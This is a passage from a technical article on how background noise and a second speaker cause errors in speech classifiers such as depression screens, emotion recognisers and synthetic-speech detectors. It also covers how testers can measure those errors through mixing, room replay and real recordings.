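A second voice that plays only in the target speaker's pauses can't hide her voice or blend with it, as an overlapping voice can. If the label still changes, the classifier has probably used the second voice as evidence about her or reacted to the loss of silence. It is worth making both an overlapping version and a pauses-only version, with the same second voice at the same gain. A third version with natural timing gives a better estimate of how often errors would occur in use.

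*LibriMix* includes 500 test mixtures at each of six nominal overlap levels from 0% to 100%. The real overlap is lower than the nominal level because the pieces of speech differ in length. Testers can calculate the real overlap from the detector output for each clean file.

An SNR of 10 dB means that the woman's speech is 10 dB louder than the brother's voice. If he speaks only during her pauses, his voice overlaps only with the recording's background, so it stands out to the classifier far more than the 10 dB figure suggests.

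### What mixing leaves out

People change how they speak in noise, which researchers call the Lombard effect. The French doctor Étienne Lombard first described it in 1911, according to *Design and Development of a Spanish Hearing Test for Speech in Noise*. In *Neural dynamics and acoustic adaptations during the Lombard effect*, 21 people produced syllables in quiet, then in noise at 80 dB, then in quiet again after a rest. They spoke louder in the noise, and two measures of voice quality also changed. All three measures returned to their starting values afterwards.

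These changes can cause errors even when the recording contains no noise, so tests that add noise to calm speech cannot reveal those errors. Hansen and Bořil played highway, crowd and pink noise (a steady hiss) through headphones to 31 people while they spoke, at levels between 65 and 90 dB. A microphone close to the mouth recorded the voice almost without noise. A speech recogniser trained on ordinary speech still made many more word errors as the headphone noise got louder, and a speaker verification program also got worse.

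The Lombard effect could cause a depression screen to miss the condition. Researchers associate a quiet voice with depression, so the classifier may rate a depressed woman as healthier when she raises her voice over a vacuum cleaner. An anger detector could wrongly classify a customer as angry when he speaks up on a busy street. On the other hand, people understand Lombard speech more easily than ordinary speech at the same SNR, so mixing noise into ordinary speech may make the target speaker harder to understand than she would really be.

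The size of the effect depends on the situation. Hansen and Bořil compared Czech speakers who read prompts to themselves in car noise with others who had to make a listener understand them. The second group raised their pitch more, and more consistently. *Noise-induced differences in the complexity of spoken language* reports that people lengthen their vowels more in babble than in white noise. In *Speakers exhibit a multimodal Lombard effect in noise*, Trujillo, Özyürek and colleagues (2021) had Dutch adults communicate verbs to each other face to face while hearing babble. They found changes in the voice only when the speakers were not gesturing.

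A tester can include the effect by copying the headphone method. The target speakers talk to a listener while hearing the noise, the microphone records only their voices, and the tester then adds the same noise to the file. The SNR should match the level of noise the speakers heard and how loudly they spoke over it. This method requires recording new speech, so it is probably best kept for the loudest conditions. Quieter noise, such as a murmured phone call in the next room, is unlikely to make anyone raise their voice much.

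Phones also process sound before saving it. *Neyshekar* (2026), a collection of Persian speech that volunteers recorded on their own devices, reports that in 67% of its 62,279 clips the device or its software had silenced the pauses almost completely. For those clips, an SNR estimate reflects the processing, not the noise in the room. In screening tests that people take on their own phones, such processing might remove a brother's faint voice from the pauses in his sister's speech but leave it in while she is talking. If the tester adds his voice to the finished file, it stays in the pauses, so the test may be harder than real use.

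The clean file also contains background noise. In RAVDESS, Kovalev and Manocha estimated it at about 38 dB below the speech, so noise added at an SNR of 60 dB is 22 dB below the existing background. Clips in the podcast dataset that Tzeng and colleagues used can be noisier, with a predicted SNR as low as 20 dB. Adding noise at 20 dB to such a clip lowers the true SNR to 17 dB. Adding it at 10 dB gives a true SNR of about 9.6 dB, so the existing background hardly matters.

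Reddy and colleagues found that volunteers' audiobook recordings, a common source of "clean" speech, varied widely in quality. They had listeners rate clips from each chapter and kept only the top quarter. Such ratings are a sensible filter, but for a test of misattribution, listeners should also report whether they can hear anyone else.

### Replaying speech in real rooms

A tester can play the recordings through loudspeakers in a real room and record them again, instead of simulating the room. In *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018), Richey, Barrios and colleagues did this with 15 hours of audiobook speech from 300 readers. They used two furnished rooms, about 3.7 by 2.7 metres and 5.7 by 4 metres, and placed 12 microphones on tables, on the ceiling, across the room and behind obstacles.

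One loudspeaker played the readers' speech from a motorised platform that turned ten degrees every hour to imitate people's head movements. Other loudspeakers played television sound, music or babble from nine overlapping voices, and one session in each room had no added sound. Near the closest microphone, the speech measured about 65 dB and the added sound about 50 dB.

For speech from the smaller room, a speech recogniser got 9.3% of words wrong on the original files, 19.0% on the replayed files with no added sound, and 33.0% on the replayed files with babble. Distance and the room therefore caused about two-fifths of the extra errors. A tester who added babble to a close recording without room effects would have missed those errors.

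Replayed speech still lacks the Lombard effect, because it doesn't get louder in noise as a live talker's voice would. The speech is read from books, and none of the added sounds is a single bystander talking, though the television comes close. The method is also slow, since each session lasted 20 hours. Someone testing a particular product could do it on a smaller scale, with two loudspeakers, an ordinary kitchen and a few of the phones that users own.

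### Recordings from actual use

Only recordings from real use combine the effects of the room, the phone's processing and the speaker's reaction to the noise. Hansen and Bořil describe one collection in which a university professor wore a recorder for entire working days. On the day they analysed, the professor spoke louder and at a higher pitch in the cafeteria, in the car and while walking than in the office.

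Reddy and colleagues argue that results on mixed recordings often don't hold for real ones, partly because the speech and the noise in a mixture come from different microphones in different rooms. Half of the 1,200 clips in their test set are real recordings.

The drawback of a real noisy recording is that there is no clean version of the same speech to compare it with. If a screening classifier mislabels a woman while her brother is talking in the background, the tester can't tell whether it would have made the same mistake without him. The tester also has to estimate the SNR and get consent from the bystanders as well as the target speaker.

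| Method | Level of each sound | Clean comparison | Room and device | Speaker reacts to the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Chosen exactly | Identical speech | Simulated | Only if recorded with noise in headphones |
| Replay in a room | Set at the loudspeakers, different at each microphone | Same speech, replayed without the added sound | Real | No |
| Actual use | Estimated afterwards | None | Real | Yes |

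A partial solution is to ask volunteers to answer the same question three times on their own phones, twice in a quiet room and once with a relative talking nearby. The two quiet answers show how much the classifier's output varies without the second voice, and the tester can compare that variation with the change in output when the relative is talking.

Mixing is the only method here that can fill every row of the table at several levels with little effort, so it makes sense to use it for most of the test. The tester can then replay a few dozen of the same pairs of voices in a real room, at the same SNR, and compare the error rates. If replay produces clearly more errors than mixing, the simulated room or distance is probably too mild, and the tester should correct it before relying on the mixed recordings.

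## How background noise changes the output

Loudness poorly predicts how much a noise will change a classifier's score. A faint hum can change a label that a loud fan does not change, because of how the classifier turns a long list of numbers into a single score.

### How a moved embedding changes the score

Many classifiers built on embeddings end with a weighted sum. If e is the embedding of the clean recording, the classifier multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, b:

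g(e) = w·e + b

Here w is the list of weights that the classifier learned in training, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a score above 0 means "depressed" and a score below 0 means "not depressed". Noise moves the embedding from e to e′, so the score changes by:

g(e′) − g(e) = w·(e′ − e)

The change in the score therefore depends only on the part of the movement that lies along w. A movement at right angles to w, however long, does not change the score.

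In an invented example, the embedding has two numbers instead of a thousand. Let w = (2, 1) and b = −4, and let the woman's clean recording have the embedding (1, 1.8). Her score is 2 + 1.8 − 4 = −0.2, which means "not depressed". The table shows how two kitchen sounds might change her score.

| Added sound | Movement of the embedding | Length of the movement | Change in score | New score | Label |
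|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud fan | (−3, +6) | 6.7 | −6 + 6 = 0 | −0.2 | Not depressed |
| Faint fridge hum | (+0.1, +0.1) | 0.14 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | +0.1 | Depressed |

The fan moves the embedding about 47 times as far as the hum does, but only the hum flips the label. The hum can flip it because her clean score was close to the threshold. If her score had been −2, the same hum would have raised it to −1.7 without changing the label.

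Borderline recordings are therefore the first to change classification, and a classifier tends to get them wrong even without added noise. *ParaCalib* (2026), which presents a depression classifier, reports that people the classifier consistently flagged by mistake had a mean score of 6.4 on the PHQ-8, a shorter version of the PHQ-9, compared with 2.6 for people it reliably cleared.

The formula is exact when the score is a weighted sum of the embedding's values. Kintsugi's classifier passes the embedding through a small neural network, so the formula holds only approximately and only for small changes in the embedding. The slope of the score at each recording replaces the weights, so the direction of change that affects the score can differ between recordings.

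A tester can measure the combined effect, including its sign, without seeing the weights or the embeddings, by subtracting the clean recording's raw score from the noisy version's. Kintsugi's first tool, for example, had two thresholds 0.1182 apart. A noise that raised a score by less than that could move a recording into or out of the middle band, but it couldn't change the result from "Signs of Depression Not Detected" to "Signs of Depression Detected".

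### Why the errors often fall in one class

If a noise moved every embedding by the same amount in the same direction, it would add the same number to every score, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. Suppose a vacuum cleaner adds 0.3 to every score. Everyone without depression whose clean score was between −0.3 and 0 becomes a false alarm. The screen also detects some depressed people it used to miss, and it misses no one new. If the vacuum cleaner subtracted 0.3 instead, all the new errors would be misses.

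Real noise shifts the embeddings of different recordings in similar, though not identical, ways. In *Prototype-Rectified Iterative Self-supervised Manifold Denoising under Severe Acoustic Shift*, Shukla, Thakur and colleagues (2026) subtracted each clip's clean embedding from its noisy one in four noisy environments. More than 90% of the energy in these differences lay in 60 directions. The researchers also describe severely noisy embeddings as drifting towards the embedding of the noise itself.

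*Drift-Augmented Scoring* (Vo, Zaheer and Park, 2026) measured the average movement separately for each class of sound. The researchers could partly predict its direction by comparing the embedding of a phrase such as "sound of dog" with the embedding of the same phrase plus a description of noise. The predicted and actual directions were generally similar in 99.0% of 1,050 measurements, but they matched only loosely, with a mean cosine of 0.31 (1 means identical directions and 0 means no relation). Both studies used models that match everyday sounds to text, so the figures may not hold for speech.

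Detectors of synthetic speech show the expected one-sided errors. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay, 2025) reports that detectors often labelled noisy recordings of real people as synthetic, mostly at an SNR of 5 dB or below. The researchers attribute these errors to distortions from noise that resemble the flaws left by speech synthesis. If a bank used such a detector, its errors would mostly inconvenience honest customers calling from noisy streets.

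Results from keyword spotting, in which a program listens for particular spoken words, also fit this explanation. *Quantization-Based Score Calibration for Few-Shot Keyword Spotting with Dynamic Time Warping* (2025) compares learned embeddings with older, hand-designed features. The embeddings were much better with the best threshold, but with thresholds estimated beforehand they could be worse than the older features at an SNR of 6 dB. Recalibrating the scores substantially improved the results in noise, which suggests that noise had shifted the scores more than it had changed their order.

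A tester with access to the embeddings can check directly whether noise moves both classes in the same direction. *What Counts as Real?* (2026) studies how voice processing affects synthetic-speech detection using directional consistency, which is the cosine between the average movement for real speech and the average movement for synthetic speech. A value near +1 means that the processing moves both classes in the same direction. The same calculation would work for noise, with depressed and non-depressed speakers as the two classes, but it ignores the length of the movements, and differences between speakers can cancel out in the averages. The mean and spread of the score differences are simpler to obtain and keep that information.

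Training may also explain some of the change in the output. If the developers recorded most of their depressed participants in noisier rooms, the classifier may have learned to associate noise itself with depression.

### Eight encoders and seven sounds

Kovalev and Manocha compared most directly how far noise moves an embedding and how much it harms the result. They tested eight encoders, the networks that turn audio into embeddings: two versions of HuBERT, three of WavLM, two of Whisper and one of wav2vec 2.0. They kept the encoders frozen (unchanged) and trained only a small classifier or decoder on top, using clean speech.

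The four tasks were identifying the intent of a spoken command, recognising emotion, verifying a speaker's identity and transcribing speech. The researchers added the seven sounds described earlier, from white noise to a ticking clock, either throughout the recording, only while the person was speaking, or only in the pauses.

The paper calls this movement drift and measures it as the cosine distance between the clean and noisy embeddings after averaging over time. Drift is 0 when the two averaged embeddings point in the same direction. Like the length in the kitchen example, it does not use the classifier's weights.

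To judge how large a drift was, they compared it with the drift between two recordings of one actor saying the same sentence in the same way. On the five HuBERT and WavLM encoders, white noise, pink noise or a musical chord in the pauses moved the embedding this far even when the added sound was 24 to 34 dB quieter than the recording's own background. On the Whisper encoders, the added sound was only 4 to 18 dB quieter than the background when it moved the embedding this far. They left wav2vec 2.0 out of the drift comparisons because its distances were too small to measure reliably.

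A listener would be unlikely to notice such faint sounds. At an SNR of 40 dB or higher, sounds in speech or in pauses lowered average performance by less than one percentage point on every task. A tester who measured only the embeddings would have reported a problem that hardly affected the output.

For sounds added throughout the recording, drift was still a good guide to which ones reduced performance most. The researchers ranked the seven sounds by drift and by loss of performance, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. Averaged over the four tasks, the correlation was 0.81 at an SNR of 20 dB, 0.86 at 10 dB and 0.88 at 0 dB. The share of time a sound was active predicted the loss less well, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.70. These figures are rough because there were only seven sounds, but they are consistent across the three SNRs.

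*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) also found that changes in embeddings accompanied more transcription errors. The researchers measured how many independent directions the embeddings vary in around each point. This number rose in loud noise and returned towards its clean value in quiet noise. The measure can't detect a shift that all recordings share, which is the kind that acts like a moved threshold, because such a shift leaves the distances between recordings unchanged.

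### Noise during speech and noise in pauses

When Kovalev and Manocha moved the same sound from the speech to the pauses, the change in the embeddings no longer matched the harm to performance. At an SNR of 30 dB, noise in the pauses changed the embeddings more for nearly every combination of sound and encoder. Noise during speech, however, usually did more harm to command recognition, speaker verification and transcription.

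The difference is clearest in transcription. At 20 dB, the nearly continuous sounds caused more drift when they filled the pauses than when they overlapped the speech, but they raised the word error rate by only 0.5 percentage points in the pauses, compared with 5.6 points during speech. In louder noise the gap in drift narrowed, and at some levels noise during speech caused both the larger drift and the larger loss of accuracy.

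A likely explanation is that a transcription system gives little weight to the directions in which noise in pauses moves the embedding, because pauses contain no words. The researchers suggest this but did not test it. They did find that the difference in drift between pauses and speech was smaller when they measured the embeddings with the encoder's layers weighted as they were for the task. For white noise at 20 dB in the command task, drift was 2.4 times as large in pauses as in speech before this weighting, and 1.7 times after it.

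Emotion recognition was the exception. At 20 dB, noise during speech did more harm than noise during pauses in only 28 of 49 combinations of sound and encoder. Emotion classifiers may get some of their information from pauses, so noise there would move the embedding in the direction of the classifier's weights. Emotion recognition is probably a better guide than transcription to how noise affects a depression screen, because the screen also relies on pauses.

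Emotion recognition was also the most sensitive task at low noise levels. The researchers estimated the background noise already present in IEMOCAP, the dataset of acted conversations, and added other sounds at that level, which raises the total noise by only about 3 dB. The most harmful of the nearly continuous sounds cut accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points on every encoder. The other three tasks lost less accuracy when sounds were added near the background levels of their own datasets.

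Noise in a pause also affects the embeddings of the speech around it, because these encoders compute each short frame's embedding partly from the audio before and after it. Kovalev and Manocha averaged only the speech frames that contained none of the added sound. In the median case, this average still drifted 28% as much as the average over all frames. The effect weakened with distance from the noise and levelled off about 200 milliseconds away.

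Removing the noisy frames before pooling is therefore too late for this kind of encoder, because the noise has already changed the frames that remain. A developer would have to silence or cut the pauses in the audio before it reaches the encoder, and cutting them would lose the information about how long they lasted.

### Synthetic speech: robust to noise, weak against compression

Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten detectors of synthetic speech against 18 kinds of audio change. They added white noise, environmental noise or music at SNRs from 40 down to 5 dB. They also altered the speech, for example by shifting its pitch or stretching it in time, and compressed it with several programs. They focused on changes that left the sound quality acceptable, according to software that estimates how people would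 rate it.

Most of the detectors worked well in noise until the signal-to-noise ratio fell to nearly 5 dB, when their performance dropped substantially. With music instead of noise, most still worked well at 5 dB. Compression did much more damage, especially compression by neural codecs, which use a neural network to shrink the file. Even Opus, a common format for internet audio, limited detection at a high bitrate of 256 kilobits per second. Shifting the pitch or changing the speed also caused severe errors in most detectors, although the recordings still sounded good.

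This order suggests that the damage doesn't depend on how bad a recording sounds. A compression program saves space by discarding details that people can't hear, and a detector may rely on those details to recognise a synthetic voice. In the formula, compression that listeners barely notice can move the embedding a long way in the direction of the weights, while an obvious hiss may move it mostly in other directions.

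The accuracy figures may also make the detectors look more robust than they would be in use. Li and colleagues calculated accuracy at the equal-error-rate threshold, where wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances are equally common. Recalculating that threshold for each type of noise would cancel the effect of any shift shared by all the scores. A bank has to set its threshold in advance, so the same shift would cause errors.

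Other studies of synthetic speech got different results. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained a detector on clean Mandarin speech. Its equal error rate rose from 0.83% on clean recordings to 16.24% at an SNR of 10 dB, a level that most of the detectors in the other study withstood. When they added noise to the training data, the same type of detector had an equal error rate of 2.55% at 10 dB. Synthetic-speech detectors therefore differ in how robust they are to noise, even at the same SNR.

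*XMAD-Bench* (2025) reports that moderate white noise did not affect a Whisper-based detector, but stronger noise did. It gives the noise as a standard deviation, 0.01 or 0.1, instead of an SNR. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, as in the earlier example, these would be SNRs of about 14 dB and −6 dB, but for quieter speech they would be lower. Comparing this result with the others would require knowing the level of the speech.

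### Emotion: a good clean score helps, a newer model may not

Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, trained 43 audio models of different ages and sizes. In one test, using podcast speech with four emotions, they trained the models on the original recordings, then added street, park and other urban noise to the test recordings at 0 dB.

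The scores here are unweighted average recall, for which guessing among four classes gives 0.25. With background noise, the best model fell from 0.609 to 0.546, and a large version of HuBERT fell from 0.570 to 0.519. A version of wav2vec 2.0 named "robust", which its developers had trained on more data, fell from 0.555 to 0.430. It lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing, while the other two lost less than a fifth of theirs.

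Models that did well on the original recordings usually did well in noise too, with a Spearman correlation of 0.953. The correlation is somewhat inflated because ten of the 43 models never learned the task and scored 0.250 on both versions. The order changed more among the better models. The "robust" model dropped from fourth place to ninth, and CNN14, an older type of network, rose from eighth to third.

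Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared many different designs, most of them older than today's leading systems, and found almost no correlation between a model's performance in noise and its year of publication (0.05) or number of parameters (0.03). Li and colleagues found that larger versions of Whisper detected synthetic speech more reliably in noise, but they compared sizes within one family of models. A developer can't assume that replacing a model with a newer or larger one will fix a noise problem.

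The best model in Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' study lost about 6 points in noise as loud as the speech, while Kovalev and Manocha's emotion classifiers lost 9 to 13 points in much quieter noise. The two results measure different things because Kovalev and Manocha used the most harmful sound, acted conversations and frozen encoders, whereas Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues adjusted their models to podcast speech, some of which already contains background noise. Both are fair measurements of "emotion recognition in noise", but a buyer who saw only one of them would be misled.

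### Speaker recognition: noise, music and babble

*UNet-Based Fusion and Exponential Moving Average Adaptation for Noise-Robust Speaker Recognition* (Gan, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of added sound on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings are of the same person.

The table gives the equal error rates in percent; guessing would give 50%. The plain system is an ordinary speaker recognition network. The adapted system first cleans the recording with two noise-reduction programs, combines the cleaned versions with the original, and uses a network also trained on noisy speech.

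| Added sound | Plain system, 10 dB | Plain system, 5 dB | Plain system, 0 dB | Adapted system, −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.67 | 5.73 | 8.56 | 7.66 |
| Music | 4.20 | 5.49 | 8.90 | 9.50 |
| Babble | 4.32 | 6.01 | 13.80 | 17.04 |

On clean recordings, the plain system had an error rate of 3.00% and the adapted one 2.55%. At −5 dB, babble caused more than twice as many errors as noise, even though the adapted system was built for noisy conditions. At 10 dB, the three sounds harmed the plain system almost equally, and babble did slightly less harm than noise. A test at 10 dB alone would not have shown how badly babble affects the system at lower SNRs.

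Gan and colleagues suspect that the noise-reduction programs sometimes suppress the target speaker along with the babble, because both are speech. One of their comparisons supports this. Leaving out one of the two programs raised the error rate at −5 dB from 7.66% to 8.48% in noise but lowered it from 17.04% to 15.74% in babble. These figures provide little evidence about the effect of one clear second voice.

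### Why one noise figure does not fit every task

"Robust to noise at 10 dB" applies to a particular combination of classifier, sound and recordings. Even with the same encoder and noise, a shift in the encoder's output that is harmless for one task can be harmful for another, because the classifier's weights are different. Changing the sound, or moving it from the speech into the pauses, changes the shift. The same shift also flips more labels if more of the clean recordings have scores close to the threshold.

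The way a study counts errors also affects how large the effect of noise appears. A rise in equal error rate from 0.83% to 16.24% is an increase of about 15 points, or about twentyfold. A rise from 15% to 30% is also 15 points, but the error rate only doubles. Neither measure can be compared directly with a fall in average recall. Some tasks involve comparing two recordings rather than applying a threshold to one. In *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), large audio models that chose between two recordings stayed stable in noise.

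The most relevant of these figures for a depression screen comes from *ParaCalib*, where background noise at 5 dB lowered the classifier's macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, from 71.9% to 62.6%. That is a serious loss, but a clinic couldn't use it to plan follow-up appointments, because the drop could come from more false alarms, more misses or both. The clinic would need the two error rates separately, measured at the threshold it uses and with the sounds common in its patients' homes.

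## Why a second voice is read as the target class

A second voice can shift an embedding, just as noise can. Because developers build these classifiers to score voices, the classifier can also score the second voice, which it can't do with a fan. If a depression screen records a woman while her brother talks nearby, some of the score he would get alone can end up in her result.

Four causes can make a classifier mistake a second voice for the target class. Pooling may average the two voices. The model may never have had to tell them apart in training. It may rely on a cue that any second voice can produce, or it may fail to select the person the user asked about. Several of these causes can affect the same recording, but a tester can often separate them because each responds to a different change in the test.

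### Misattribution or degradation

Accuracy can fall when a second person talks, even if the class of that person's voice doesn't carry over to the target speaker. Emotion classifiers, for example, get worse when another person talks, but some of that loss could occur with any sound of the same loudness. Degradation occurs if the brother's voice masks his sister's, so that the screen has less of her speech to work with and makes more of the errors it already tended to make. To find misattribution, the tester has to change the class of the second voice and keep its level and timing the same.

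Suppose a tester takes recordings of 100 women without depression and mixes each one first with the voice of someone who isn't depressed, then with the voice of someone who is. The table gives made-up false alarm counts for two classifiers.

| Second voice | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Person without depression | 20 | 12 |
| Person with depression | 20 | 28 |

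Both classifiers average 20 false alarms per 100 mixed recordings, so their overall accuracy is the same. But B produces 16 more false alarms when the second voice belongs to a depressed person, so the second voice's class affects its results. A's errors don't depend on that class and could come from masking or from a reaction to any second voice.

It also helps to run the classifier on each second voice alone. A depressed brother whom the classifier would rate as healthy is unlikely to push his sister's score towards "depressed", so a test that relies only on his diagnosis could miss the effect. If her score consistently moves towards the score his voice gets alone, that is stronger evidence of misattribution than a changed label.

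Researchers in target speech extraction, which recovers one person's speech from a mixture, have to make a similar distinction. Their programs sometimes return a perfectly clear voice that belongs to the wrong person. *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that averages over a dataset can hide these rare but serious cases. It recommends checking whether each output is more similar to the target's speech than to any other speaker's.

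*Speaker-Consistent Grounding for Confusion-Resilient LLM-Based Target Speech Extraction* (2026) applies this idea to words. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and the researchers count a "content switch" if the transcript matches the other speaker's words better than the target's. *EvoTSE* (2026) reports how often the output matches the target worse than the original mixture did and, separately, the average quality of the remaining outputs. The first figure only approximates the number of wrong speakers, because a badly distorted recording of the right person could also be counted.

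### The second voice enters the average

Suppose a depression screen gives every short frame of a recording a score and then averages the scores. A result above 0 means "depressed". The woman's frames each score −1, and her brother's each score +2. If his speech fills a share p of the frames and hers fills the rest, the average is:

−1 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3p − 1

If he speaks in 40% of the frames, the average is +0.2, and the screen labels her as depressed. Her label changes once he speaks in more than one third of the frames. In 30 seconds of detected speech, that is just over 10 seconds, even though she talks for almost twice as long.

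More generally, if her frames are a distance a below the threshold and his are a distance b above it, the break-even share is a / (a + b). If her frames scored −0.2 instead of −1, the break-even share would be 0.2 / 2.2, or about 9%, so less than three seconds of his voice would be enough. As with noise, the people most at risk are those whose own scores are close to the threshold.

The example gives every frame equal weight. Many systems instead use attention pooling, in which the network learns how much weight to give each frame. Thienpondt and Demuynck (2024), in *Speaker Embeddings With Weakly Supervised Voice Activity Detection For Efficient Speaker Diarization*, examined these weights in a speaker recognition network. The network gave high weights to speech and low weights to silence and noise, although its training data had no labels showing which frames contained speech. Vowels got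 higher weights than consonants.

Such weights help against fan noise, but they may not help when a brother talks in his sister's pauses, because his frames contain clear speech and can receive high weights too. If each of his frames counted twice as much as each of hers, the break-even share would fall from one third to one fifth. In Thienpondt and Demuynck's test with loud babble, however, the network gave low weights to frames with prominent interfering speakers, probably because it couldn't determine which speaker was dominant. A network trained to detect depression might learn different weights.

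Leaving the second voice's frames out of the pool doesn't always remove its influence either. In *Mitigating Non-Target Speaker Bias in Guided Speaker Embedding*, Horiguchi, Ashihara and colleagues (2025) studied a network that receives the audio and a record of when the target and the other people are talking. It pools only the frames in which the target talks, which should reduce the brother's share to zero in the kitchen example.

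The researchers took a recording of the target speaker mixed with another person and repeated the part where only the other person was talking. The longer this part lasted, the less the mixture's embedding resembled the one from the target's clean speech. They traced the problem to components that average features over the whole recording before the final pooling. One of these uses its average to weight the features, so the other person's speech affects how the network processes the target's.

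When Horiguchi and colleagues calculated those averages only from the target's frames, the error rate stayed stable however long the other person talked alone. This is strong evidence that averaging caused the problem, at least for speaker embeddings. Deleting the other person's solo speech instead made the original network much less accurate when at least 75% of the target's speech was overlapped, because the network could no longer use the solo speech to work out what to ignore in the overlap.

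#### Why overlapping speech does not follow the sum

The calculation works best when people take turns. Scores don't add up the way sound pressures do when two people talk at once. A frame in which the woman and her brother both talk contains a new sound, and its score may not be the average of −1 and +2, or even between them.

*A Teacher-Student approach for extracting informative speaker embeddings from speech mixtures* (Cord-Landwehr, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2023) compares the embedding of each two-person mixture with the embeddings of the two clean voices, using a conventional speaker recognition network. On average, the mixture's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to one speaker's and 0.22 to the other's.

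Simply averaging the two speakers' embeddings would give different similarities. The clean embeddings had a mean similarity of −0.09 to each other, so an equal average would have a similarity of about 0.67 to each speaker. An unequal average with a similarity of 0.78 to the first speaker would still have a similarity of about 0.55 to the second. The measured similarity to the second speaker was 0.22, which suggests that the mixture's embedding points partly in a direction found in neither speaker's clean embedding.

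*Frame-wise and overlap-robust speaker embeddings for meeting diarization* (2023) shows a similar result in frame-by-frame plots of embeddings. When two people talked at once, the embeddings from a conventional network formed no recognisable pattern between the two speakers.

The harm from overlap also doesn't grow in proportion to the share of the target's speech that is overlapped. Horiguchi and colleagues tested a conventional network on mixtures with three interfering speakers, using only the parts where the target talked alone. Its equal error rate was 2.59% when 50 to 75% of the target's speech was overlapped, but 14.37% when 75 to 100% was. Much of that increase probably comes from degradation, because the network had very little clear speech left.

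A tester can check for averaging with the test version where the second voice talks only in the pauses. If averaging is the cause, the score should move steadily from the target's clean score towards the second voice's own score as the second voice fills a larger share of the frames. The comparison recording should replace the second voice with background sound of the same length, because longer pauses alone can change the score. With overlapping speech, the result is more likely to depend on which voice is louder and may change suddenly.

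### Training never required the distinction

If every training recording contains only one person, a model can get all the labels right without learning whose voice it is analysing. Kintsugi's later screen was trained on recordings of this kind. Ordinary voice activity detectors are even less helpful here, because their training labels count anyone's speech as speech.

Yang and colleagues tested whether this kind of training or the design of the network causes the problem. In their task, foreground voice activity detection, a detector should mark a frame only if it contains speech from the foreground speaker. Everyone else's speech counts as negative, like silence. The foreground speaker is the person with the most sustained speech, even if someone else is briefly louder. The detector has no enrolment sample, so it has to work out who that person is.

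To teach this, the researchers added one to three other voices to some of the training recordings. They processed these voices to sound distant and kept them up to 15 dB quieter than the foreground speaker. They left the labels unchanged, so a frame with only an added voice still counted as negative. They also trained networks of the same designs with a conventional recipe for voice activity detection.

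#### The background false-alarm rate

The Mix-Interference benchmark starts with clean audiobook speech from a foreground speaker. Each clip has a version with noise and five versions with noise and a competing speaker, at SNRs of 17, 15, 13, 11 and 9 dB. Yang and colleagues shift the competing speech by up to ten seconds in either direction, so it behaves like an intermittent bystander and sometimes falls in the foreground speaker's pauses. Those pauses are where they measure the background false-alarm rate:

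background false-alarm rate = P(detector marks the frame | foreground speaker silent and background active)

This rate is the fraction of frames that the detector marks as foreground speech, out of those in which the foreground speaker is silent and the background is active. A frame counts as active if it is more than 6 dB louder than the same frame in a reference recording without the competing speaker. Including every frame in which the foreground speaker is silent would make the rate look better, because most of those frames are easy to classify.

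A detector that never marked anything would have a perfect rate of 0, so Yang and colleagues also report the F1 score for detecting the foreground speaker, which would be low for such a detector.

The reference recordings in Mix-Interference have louder noise than the versions with a competing speaker, at an SNR of about 6 dB rather than about 15 dB. A frame therefore counts only when the competing voice rises well above this louder noise, so the rate probably describes mainly that speaker's loudest moments. A tester who copies the method should use the same noise level in both recordings.

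The detectors trained to ignore competing speech had background false-alarm rates of 0.05 at 17 dB and at most 0.40 at 9 dB. Their foreground F1 scores were between 0.88 and 0.92. Networks of the same designs with conventional training were among the systems whose false-alarm rates exceeded 0.8 with the loudest competing voice. A detector with an enrolment sample had a false-alarm rate of about 0.23 at every level, but was much worse at detecting the foreground speaker.

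Two quite different network designs, Mamba and LSTM, gave similar results with the same training, which supports the conclusion that training matters more than design. Even so, the better detectors marked up to two-fifths of the counted frames (a rate of 0.40) as the wrong person's speech.

#### Music as a control

A detector might mark a frame because it contains a voice or because it contains any sound at all. Yang and colleagues separated these possibilities using the replayed recordings of the VOiCES corpus, in which the added sound is music, babble or television. They abbreviate television as "tele" and call it telephone in one place, but Richey and colleagues, who made the corpus, took the sound from films and television shows.

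| Detector | Music | Television | Babble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to ignore other voices (Mamba) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Silero | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

In the table, Silero's false-alarm rate on background sound was 0.15 higher for babble than for music, so it reacted to voices in particular. For the Mamba detector, the difference was only 0.06. Television is a less clear test of competing speech because soundtracks also contain music and effects.

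Another experiment suggests that the added voices are only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues briefly trained one detector with their full recipe and another with the same recipe minus the competing voices. Without those voices, the rate at 9 dB in Mix-Interference rose from 0.357 to 0.462, a much smaller difference than between the two complete training recipes. In the VOiCES recordings, it rose by 0.09 for music, 0.07 for babble and 0.05 for television. The rate for music changed most, but it should have changed least if the added voices had taught the detector only to reject other people's speech.

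Other parts of the recipe may have taught some of the same distinction. It also includes a few clips of only distant speech, labelled as negative. A detector could learn from these that faint, echoing voices don't count, even if it is never trained on a clip with two people in it.

The detector seems to have learned to rely partly on loudness. The competing voices in training were never louder than the foreground speaker. When the researchers added noise with the spectrum of speech, 5 dB louder than the foreground speaker, the detector tended to suppress that speaker's voice. This is a concern for depression screening, where the target speaker may be the quietest person in the room.

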